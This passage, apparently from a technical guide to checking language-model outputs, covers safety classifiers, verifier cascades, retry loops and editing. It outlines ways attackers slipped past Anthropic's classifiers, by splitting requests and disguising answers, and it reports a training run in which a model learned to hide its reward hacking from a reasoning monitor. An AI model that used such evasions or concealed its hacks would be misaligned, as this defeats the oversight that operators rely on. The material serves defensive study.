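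A second version used a smaller model for the classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. These classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject more. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting a larger model to act as the judge, using three styles of prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

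Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants got automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the first successes.

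### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, uncovered two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the input classifier by breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. They could get past the output classifier by making the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the prompt. These methods made the model less useful to the attacker, lowering its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with another. But because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduced accuracy less.

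Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the response against it as the generator writes. They compared it with a rebuilt version of the older design and later with two designs that needed less computation. In each case, red-teamers looked for a single attack that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

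| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

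The exchange classifier's discovery rate was less than half that of the older design, but this rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, the 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier would have produced about four, with about a one in five chance of producing two or fewer. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, all of which read both sides of the conversation. They had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per 1,000. Eight is too few to rank the three systems. The classifiers also protected different models in each test, and the later tests used some new questions and offered larger rewards.

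### How a cascade saves money

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

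In their system the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of exchanges went on to the second stage. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute (0.333 ÷ 0.433), which matches the reported share. Running the second stage on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The measured reduction from the original exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from newer models and more efficient software.

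By the same calculation, average compute would fall by only 23% even if the first stage escalated nothing, so larger savings required a first stage that used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which uses almost none. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, so average compute fell from 0.433 units to roughly 0.055. That is about 8 times less, in line with the saving they measured. The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute for one of the company's large models.

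For escalated exchanges, the final score combines the raw scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of past attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token doesn't stop a harmless response.

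The second stage of any cascade can't catch bad exchanges that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 95% of bad exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Operators therefore set the first stage's threshold for escalation low. Skilled attackers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. About 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreaks for the version with a probe.

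Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate at 0.05% on a month of real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic reports that this is 87% lower than the 0.38 points of its first version. The new design doesn't explain most of that fall, because the rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Better training data and thresholds probably explain more of it. The cascade and the probe mainly reduced the cost of running the system.

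### When violations are rare

Even if a verifier refuses only 0.05% of exchanges, most of those refusals may be mistakes. Suppose it checks a million exchanges, 10 of which break the rules. If it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, about 500 of its 509 refusals are mistakes.

| | Verifier blocks | Verifier releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges that break the rules | 9 | 1 | 10 |
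| Harmless exchanges | 500 | 999,490 | 999,990 |
| Total | 509 | 999,491 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 blocks (1.8%) are right. The bank's verifier in the earlier example had a false rejection rate of 5%, 100 times as high, yet 64% of its rejections were right. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of responses that are bad. One in ten of the bank's drafts was bad, compared with one in 100,000 responses here. For half of the blocks to be right, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.0009%.

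Whether mistaken blocks matter depends on what the operator does after a block. If the user merely has to rephrase a question, 500 mistaken blocks in a million may be acceptable in order to stop 9 dangerous answers. If the operator closed an account after a single block, it would punish about 55 innocent users for every guilty one. Repeated blocks are better evidence of misuse, and Anthropic suggests investigating users who keep triggering the classifiers.

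Low base rates are another reason to use a cascade. If 10 in a million exchanges are bad, and the first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges, including all 10 bad ones, then one in 5,500 exchanges reaching the second stage is bad, compared with one in 100,000 overall. A careful, compute-intensive check at the second stage is therefore more likely to be right when it flags an exchange.

### OpenAI's safety reasoner

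OpenAI also uses a low-compute first stage, but its second stage is a model that applies written rules. The internal model is called Safety Reasoner, and gpt-oss-safeguard is its public version. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out conversations that touch on the subject. Safety Reasoner then checks the main model's output against a detailed list of categories, and the result determines how the system responds.

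OpenAI says it can update the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. The safety reasoning that allows this flexibility took up to 16% of all the computing power used in some launches. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, which covers one narrow group of dangers, but a verifier that writes out its reasoning will generally use more computing power than one that produces a score.

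Reasoning about the rules does not always produce better verdicts either. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, on two public test sets. On one, a set of messages to a chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3%, the general-purpose model GPT-5 81.0%, and the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard between 79% and 80%, so all of them still made many errors.

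A written policy is a practical way for an operator such as the bank to start, since it requires no training examples. If one rule later accounts for most of the traffic or most of the errors, the bank can collect labelled cases and train a classifier for that rule.

### One check or several at GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions, shows how a public body made these choices. Attempts to break an early version exposed problems that its developers did not think better prompts could solve. The decision record *Output guardrails* (July 2024) compares three ways of checking each answer.

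| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Clear which rule failed; a different model for each rule | Slower, more expensive, more likely to hit usage limits |
| One call that covers all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent; a complex prompt may fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accurate, tailored verdicts | Needs many examples and retraining |

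The team had a deadline for a pilot and chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had shown good accuracy in their tests and was faster and cost less than separate calls. They accepted that they would have no fine-tuned model to compare it with, and that they had yet to study whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the verdict. They planned to watch for false rejections, which would make the service less useful. They considered false acceptances tolerable during the pilot because it was closed to the public.

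GOV.UK Chat kept the single check after replacing the model that first ran it. The service had moved to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by October 2025, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, still describes one call that compares the answer with a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. If the answer breaks any rules, the call returns their numbers, for example "3, 4". Identifying the broken rules recovers some of the transparency that the team expected to lose by combining the checks.

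Other checks run before the answer. An ordinary program rejects questions that contain an email address, a phone number or a card number, and a model call looks for jailbreak attempts. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts during two pilots. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced in May that the assistant would open to all users of the GOV.UK app. Automated monitoring of live conversations now also flags possible problems for people to review. This monitoring matters more in a public service than in the pilot, where the team could accept missed violations.

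### The objection about delay

A verifier that has to approve the whole response makes the user wait. Most chat services display text as the model writes it, so the user can start reading almost at once. If the service instead holds back a 300-token response from a generator that writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits six seconds for the first word.

A verdict can add very little delay. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (2026), Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that small safety models would return a verdict in a millisecond or less on a chip their company has designed but not yet built. They put this at 38 to 39 times faster than on a current NVIDIA processor, which would therefore take about 40 milliseconds at most. But a judge that writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second adds four seconds.

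Operators deal with the delay in three ways.

| Method | Wait for the first word | What the user has seen when the verifier objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | The full writing time plus the check | Nothing |
| Stream it and halt midway | Almost none | Everything up to the halt |
| Check after release | None | The whole response |

GOV.UK Chat holds each answer until it passes the check. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an average response time of 10.7 seconds. Most users found this acceptable, but they were more satisfied when testers simulated faster answers. The check accounts for only part of that time, since the service also searches for guidance and writes the answer. According to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a news report, switching to more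 powerful models increased response times, and the developers are exploring ways to show partial answers sooner.

Anthropic's classifiers halt the response midway. This suits dangers that build up over a long, detailed answer, because the first few sentences of a weapons recipe are of little use without the rest. It would not suit the bank's payment figure, because the customer would see £393.33 as soon as the model wrote it and might not read a later correction. Halting midway also means the system can't try again without the user noticing, since they have already seen part of the first attempt.

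OpenAI introduced a variation for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, monitor the generator as it writes. If they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, and blocks the response only if the check confirms the harm. Most users never notice a delay, and a false alarm from the probe causes a short pause instead of a refusal. If the safeguards still block a harmless request, OpenAI gives the user an easy way to retry on a less capable model.

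Checking a response after release avoids the delay. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way and intervenes if it finds unsafe content. The user may already have read or copied the response by then, so this method works best for minor rules, such as tone, and for spotting patterns across many conversations.

A bank could combine these methods by streaming general explanations and holding back any sentence that contains a payment figure until a program has checked it. The customer would then wait only for the sentences where a mistake would do the most damage.

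### When no verdict arrives

A verifier can crash, time out or return something other than a verdict, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to the response in those cases. Releasing it is called failing open, and withholding it is called failing closed.

Suppose the verifier in the million-exchange example fails at random on 0.1% of exchanges, or 1,000 in all. If the system fails closed, it withholds about 1,000 harmless responses, twice as many as the verifier wrongly flags. If it fails open, it releases 1,000 unchecked responses, with about a 1% chance that any of them contains a violation. Failing open therefore looks better when failures are random. But an attacker who could cause failures on purpose, perhaps with a conversation too long for the verifier to process in time, could get every harmful response released, so a safeguard against deliberate misuse should fail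 closed.

The bank's assistant should too, because with one draft in ten wrong, 1,000 unchecked responses would include about 100 wrong ones. Before giving up on a response, the bank could run the verifier again or use a cheaper one with a stricter threshold. If neither produced a verdict, the bank would send the customer a fixed message or transfer them to a member of staff.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of the company's Astra models for unauthorised behaviour. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get the chance to review the action and let it continue. When another program is using the model and no person is available to review the action, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

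Missing verdicts are a particular problem for prompted judges. The automated grader in Anthropic's public test was a Claude model with instructions to compare answers, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. A model trained to avoid dangerous material may decline to judge the responses that most need a verdict. Running the grader again solved most cases, but a live system needs a rule for the rest. A mask that restricts the last word of the judgement to "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" ensures that the program always receives a verdict it can read, but a verdict forced from a model that was about to refuse may mean little.

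A verifier can block a response only if the surrounding software enforces its verdict. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Operators therefore have to test the whole system, including what reaches the user after the verifier flags a response.

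## Regenerating a rejected response

Once the software has withheld a rejected draft, the customer still needs an answer. The usual next step is to have the generator write another draft and to judge that one too. With a limit of three attempts, the bank's loop looks like this in pseudocode:

```
answer(question):
    prompt = question
    repeat up to 3 times:
        draft = generate(prompt)
        verdict, reason = judge(question, draft)
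        if verdict is "approve":
            release draft and stop
        prompt = question + draft + reason
    refuse, or pass the question to a member of staff
```

When the verifier rejects a draft, it gives a reason, and the system adds both the draft and the reason to the next prompt. Each new draft goes through every check again, because a retry that corrects a payment error may contain invalid JSON.

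Software differs in what it does when the last attempt fails. *Trust, but Verify* (Rajpal, 2023), a talk by the founder of Guardrails AI, describes a similar loop that ends in an error if no draft passes. But the toolkit also has a "no-op" setting, which records a failed check and lets the response through. Lu and colleagues, who gave models up to ten attempts at each test question, kept the last draft even if the verifier had rejected it. That does no harm in a benchmark, where a blank answer would score zero anyway, but at the bank it would send the customer a payment figure that had failed its check.

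### Three ways to try again

The loop above uses feedback. An operator can also run the same prompt again, or tighten the rules for the next attempt.

| Method | What changes | Effect on the loan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only the random draw | The generator may or may not repeat the flat-interest mistake |
| Feedback | The prompt now includes the failed draft and the reason | The generator can see that the payment assumes flat interest |
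| Tighter rules | An added instruction, a banned span of text or a mask | The working must state a monthly rate of 0.5% before the payment |

Resampling relies on chance to produce a correct response. Suppose the generator gives the correct payment, £365.06, in 60% of drafts, and a program checks the figure perfectly. Three more attempts then include a correct figure 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But resampling replaces the whole draft, including the parts that were fine, so a draft with the right payment may introduce a new error, such as telling the customer to take the loan.

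With feedback, the bank's verifier might explain that the payment was calculated using flat interest, when interest is due only on the outstanding balance. The generator can then recalculate the payment over 36 months at 0.5% a month and get £365.06. This requires a verifier that can diagnose the mistake. A program that only compares two figures can report that they differ or supply the right one, which the generator then only has to copy.

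The feedback can come from several sources. Wang and colleagues describe Self-Refine, in which the generator criticises its own draft, and Self-Debug, in which the generator receives the results of running its code. In REFINER, a separate critic model comments on the reasoning until it has no more hints or the attempts run out. Running code gives the generator evidence it did not have before, whereas a model that rereads its own flat-interest calculation may accept the result again.

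Tighter rules work best when the verifier has found a specific, recurring fault. The bank could add an instruction to use the standard repayment formula. Banning the text "393.33" would achieve little, since the generator could write 393.34 instead. A mask that forces the generator to include the monthly rate in its working would help more, but it is a reasoning constraint and so carries the risks described earlier. If the draft had failed because of invalid JSON, the bank could apply a format mask to the second attempt only. The mask would ensure that the retry has the right format, while drafts that pass the first time would still be sampled from the model's own probabilities, which masking can distort.

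A retry can also make things worse. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a system that replaces every flagged answer with a second attempt. The number of correct answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

where N is the number of flagged answers and π is the share of them that are really wrong. R is the share of those wrong answers that the retry corrects, and D is the share of wrongly flagged, correct answers that it spoils. In the bank's earlier example, the verifier rejected 80 bad drafts and 45 good ones. If retries corrected 60% of the bad drafts and spoiled 10% of the good ones, the bank would gain 48 correct answers and lose 4 or 5.

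The measured gain was much smaller. A model initially answered 27.8% of 1,319 questions correctly. Replacing every flagged answer with a retry raised the number of correct answers by 8. Using further tests to choose between the old and new answers instead raised it by 15. Neither gain was statistically significant. The bank's loop offers some protection because it also checks the retry.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

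Let p be the chance that a draft is right, t the chance that the verifier passes a right draft, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that it passes a wrong one. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The verifier approves a right draft, with probability pt.
- The verifier approves a wrong draft, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects the draft, and the loop starts again.

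If every attempt uses the same prompt and its errors are independent of the others, a rejection puts the system back exactly where it started. The balance between right and wrong approvals is therefore the same on the tenth attempt as on the first:

share of released answers that are right = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The denominator is the chance that an attempt ends in approval. If that chance is one in four, approval takes four attempts on average, so in general

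average number of attempts = 1 ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The bank's verifier has t = 0.95 and f = 0.2. The table shows how much its results depend on the generator.

| p | Approved and right | Approved and wrong | Share of released answers that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 2% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 28.5% | 14% | 67% | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 4.75% | 19% | 20% | 4.2 |

When only one draft in twenty is right, four out of five released answers are wrong, even though the verifier catches 80% of wrong drafts. More attempts do not help, because each one can lead to a wrong approval as well as a right one. A better generator or a stricter verifier does help. If the bank could cut f to 0.02 without lowering t, the share of right answers in the last row would rise from 20% to 71%, but approval would take 15 attempts on average.

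Lu and colleagues tested this prediction with 144 pairings of generator and verifier. The predicted improvement in accuracy followed the measured improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the version with a limit. With at most N attempts, the chance that the customer receives a right answer is

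(share of released answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance of approval on each attempt. For p = 0.05, that chance rises from 5% with one attempt to 11% with three and 19% with ten. The chance of receiving a wrong answer rises from 19% to 45% and then 75%. The limit does not change how trustworthy a released answer is, but it does determine how many customers get a wrong answer where they would otherwise have got a refusal.

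### Where to set the limit

Real questions differ in difficulty, which is another reason to stop early. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 questions. A draft has a 90% chance of being right for 8,000 of them and a 5% chance for the other 2,000.

| Attempt | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,935 | 540 | 93% |
| 2 | 927 | 310 | 75% |
| 3 | 162 | 223 | 42% |
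| 4 | 55 | 169 | 25% |
| 5 | 34 | 128 | 21% |

Most easy questions pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are almost all on hard ones. An answer that passes on the fifth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than one that passes on the first. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed, the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that rechecked the same answers underestimated the problem.

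The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong payment figure does compared with the good a right one does. If the two are equal, the bank should stop after two attempts, because the third releases more wrong figures than right ones. If the harm is four times the good, it should stop after one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this calculation for programming tasks. At the time, many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying again until their code passed its tests. Each task's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set then showed which of the passing programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed lost between zero and eight points, and no answer scored zero. With a realistic penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts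 was often five or fewer even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one, however often it tries, if the strong model's first drafts are right more often than the weak model's approved drafts. In the table of p values above, the model with p = 0.3 reaches 67%, so an unchecked model that is right 70% of the time beats it with a single draft. Several of the weaker models they tested could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

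Later evidence supports the ceiling but complicates the comparison between weak and strong models. Iyengar reanalysed public data from 26 models, most of them now old, and found that f rises as generators improve. On one set of programming tasks, the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. Suppose the bank buys a better generator that raises p from 0.9 to 0.95, but its subtler mistakes double f to 0.4. The share of released answers that are right would rise only from 97.7% to 97.8%, and the main gain would be fewer retries. Because f can change with the generator, the bank should measure its verifier again whenever it switches.

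The limit also affects how strict the verifier should be. Iyengar studied a model that repairs faults in real software and a second model that judges the repairs. When the system had only one attempt, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of faults it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and nothing replaced them. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. This analysis counted a refusal as no better than a wrong answer. A bank would rather refuse than quote a wrong payment, so it has reason to be strict even with a single attempt.

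An operator can save money by stopping at the first approved draft instead of always producing a fixed number. In Iyengar's test on programming problems, this cut the cost by 5% to 25% with almost no loss of accuracy. But each attempt in a long run of retries costs more than usual. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that models write longer responses to the questions they most often get wrong.

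### When the same error keeps coming back

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. In practice, a model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong again. Llama-3-8B, a small model, succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure was 61%, by Iyengar's calculation, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

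Switching to another generator helps less than expected because different models fail on many of the same problems. Splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 it would have added if their failures had been unrelated.

Verifiers repeat their errors too. Suppose the generator cannot answer a certain group of questions, and the verifier passes 20% of its wrong answers. If each verdict is independent, the system releases a wrong answer 49% of the time when allowed three attempts and 89% of the time when allowed ten. But if the verifier always passes the wrong answers to one question in five and always rejects the others, the system releases a wrong answer 20% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed. Consistent errors therefore do less damage here than random ones, but the bank can't remove them by asking the verifier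 again.

In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, which left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 drafts per question.

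The worst case for the bank is a verifier that makes the same mistake as the generator. A verifier that also calculates flat interest would reject every draft with the correct figure, £365.06, and the loop would continue until a draft contained the wrong one, £393.33. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers pass more wrong answers from models similar to themselves, and that a verifier from a different model family usually improves results more. For standard loans, a program that applies the repayment formula avoids the problem.

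If two drafts fail for the same reason, a third from the same prompt is unlikely to be worth generating. Adding feedback, changing the instruction or referring the case to a person is more likely to change the result.

### Checking before the response is complete

A verifier can run after every token, after a block of fixed length, after each reasoning step, or once the response is complete. If a 300-token draft goes wrong near the start, checking only the complete response means discarding all 300 tokens, while checking every 32 tokens may mean discarding only 32. However, earlier checks give the verifier less text to judge from, so it may reject reasoning that looks unpromising at first but would have turned out well.

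Systems that search for a solution often check individual steps. Wang and colleagues describe Tree-of-Thought, in which a model proposes several possible next steps, rates them, drops the weak ones and can return to an earlier step. For the loan, such a system could reject the step "interest = £12,000 × 6% × 3" before the generator went on to divide by 36.

In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (November 2026) tested checks on blocks in diffusion language models. Unlike the models described so far, a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Standard versions never change a token once they have placed it, so an early mistake stays.

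Oh and colleagues first tested how hard such mistakes are to repair. They took 77 Sudoku puzzles that a model had failed, blanked out only the incorrect answer cells and had the model fill them in again. This fixed only 6 puzzles, because the rest of the text still supported the old digits. Letting the model rewrite part of its reasoning as well raised the number to 13. They concluded that the model should rewrite a whole region at once.

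Their method, DiVR, works in this way:

1. The generator fills in a block of 32 tokens.
2. A verifier scores the unfinished response on how likely it is to end in a correct answer.
3. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternative versions of the block.
4. The system keeps the version with the highest score, which may be the original, and moves on to the next block.

The system does this at most three times per response. The verifier reuses the generator's weights and adds about 1% more weights of its own. To train it, Oh and colleagues needed to know only whether each finished response was correct, not where it had gone wrong. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and programming problems for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters.

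| Method | Accuracy | Cost relative to one draft |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 35.3% | 1 |
| Regenerating low-scoring blocks | 43.4% | 1.9–3.5 |
| Best of four complete drafts, same verifier | 44.9% | 3.7–4.0 |
| Four parallel drafts, ranked by the generator's confidence | 39.1% | 3.8–4.0 |
| Sixteen drafts, cut to four by the generator's own judgement | 37.3% | 5.2–7.4 |

Regenerating blocks brought most of the benefit of writing four complete drafts, usually with much less computation. Both methods that used the trained verifier beat the two that relied on the generator to judge its own output. On school arithmetic, DiVR corrected 154 answers, and 114 of them changed in the first block. The verifier's first score was below the threshold for 76% of the solutions that would have ended wrong, and also for 22% of those that would have ended right. These false alarms do little harm, since the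 system can keep the original block.

*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. A diffusion model may place a closing bracket while the space before it is still blank, and an ordinary grammar check cannot handle text with gaps. An earlier method assumed that a gap could hold any number of tokens, so it could accept a `for` loop in C with only one blank between its brackets, although the loop needs two semicolons there. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* instead fills the gaps in several ways, using guesses drawn from the model's predictions. If a parser finds that at least one of these versions can still become valid code, the system accepts the token. Otherwise the model must propose another.

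This check accepts a token only after finding a workable version of the text, so it doesn't approve dead ends, but it can reject a good token if all its guesses are bad. With ten guesses, it recognised 98.1% and 97.3% of workable texts for the two models in a preliminary test. After a set number of failed proposals in a row, the system falls back on a version of the text that the parser has already approved. In nearly every setting, almost all of the output was grammatically valid, and the added running time was negligible. The method enforces a grammar as a mask does, but by proposing, checking and trying again.

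### Outputs that merely pass

Every regeneration loop selects drafts that the verifier approves, even if they break the rule. For example, if the bank's verifier rejects "this loan is a great fit for you" and returns the reason that it is a recommendation, the generator might then write "most customers in your position choose this loan". This still encourages the customer to take the loan, but the verifier may pass it. Feedback makes this more likely because it points the generator towards the wording that caused the rejection. Adding feedback may therefore raise both p and f.

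The effect becomes stronger when a developer trains the generator on the verdicts. One common method uses approved drafts as examples of good answers. With p = 0.3 and the bank's verifier, a third of those examples would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues warn of such mislabelled examples in the training of reasoning models. The worst examples would come from the hardest questions, because answers to those pass only after many attempts.

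Another method rewards the model directly for passing verification. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour violations the monitor misses if breaking a rule still increases the reward after subtracting the expected penalty.

Google saw something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised a model for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) when the model mentioned the hack in its reasoning trace. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned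 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A verifier that read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

A bank that never trains a model can still create this pressure if its staff keep adjusting the prompt until more drafts pass. The approval rate would rise whether the answers were improving or only getting better at passing. To tell the difference, the bank needs a measure that isn't used to approve drafts or adjust the prompt, such as a random sample of released answers checked by hand.

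## Editing a response instead of regenerating it

A new draft replaces everything, including the parts that were already right. Suppose a response contains 20 factual statements and the generator gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. A new draft would then be fully correct about 54% of the time (0.97^20). If the current draft has one wrong statement and the verifier has found it, an editor might correct it 90% of the time and introduce an error elsewhere 5% of the time. Editing would then produce a fully correct response about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95).

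This calculation assumes that the verifier has found every fault and that nothing else in the response depends on the wrong statement. The second assumption is often false when the response contains reasoning.

### Forms of editing

The simplest edit deletes or blanks out a span of text. A program can recognise a card number by its pattern and replace it with asterisks without calling a model. Redaction works if the response is still useful afterwards. The bank could delete a stray "I'd take this loan" from the end of an otherwise good answer, but deleting £393.33 would leave the customer's question unanswered.

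An editor can also correct a statement against a source. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system of this kind that could edit text from any model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs support.
2. For each question, a search engine finds five web pages, and a ranking model picks the most relevant passage.
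3. The language model works out what answer the text implies and what answer the passage implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model first identifies the words to change and then rewrites the text with as few other changes as possible.

In one example, the original text has the nose switching between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the editor changes only the time. The system discards edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

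Gao and colleagues scored edits on two measures, because an editor could get perfect support from sources by replacing the whole text with a web page. Attribution is the share of sentences that the sources fully support. Preservation is

1 − (number of character changes ÷ length of the original)

with a minimum of zero, and it also falls to zero if human raters find that the edit changed the text's intent. On text from three models of the time, RARR significantly improved attribution and preserved much more of the original than earlier editors did. But attribution is not the same as truth, since a source can be wrong. The bank has an advantage here because it can check statements about its loans against its own documents.

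Later work found larger gains with other methods. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), RARR raised one attribution score for GPT-3.5 text only from 0.305 to 0.315, while another method, FIDES, raised it from 0.384 to 0.519.

A third approach is to train a model to rewrite the whole response. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains small models to read a question and an answer and write a new answer, copying what is good and correcting the rest. The training data paired original answers with corrections by GPT-4, another large model and human annotators. The editor first learned to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. Ji and colleagues argue that a small model is enough because correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one. The same editor can also serve many generators, including those available only through an API.

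In one test, an editor with 7 billion parameters revised the answers of 11 models. On average, helpfulness rose by 68.9% on two sets of dialogue tasks and by 21.9% on two sets of safety questions, where harmlessness rose by 23.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, reliability rose by only 4.0% on average and fell by 1.2% for GPT-4, the strongest of the 11. On one of the safety sets, the editor made three models' answers less helpful. The bank might use a small editor like this to improve tone, but it would have little reason to trust one to correct a stronger model's payment calculation.

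Rewriting the whole response also means waiting for the complete draft. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a successor, works one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones. If the generator then continues from the corrected sentence, later sentences can build on the correction.

### When an edit creates a contradiction

Suppose the loan draft also gives the total interest and the total to repay, both calculated with flat interest. The verifier reports that the payment is wrong, and the editor changes only that figure.

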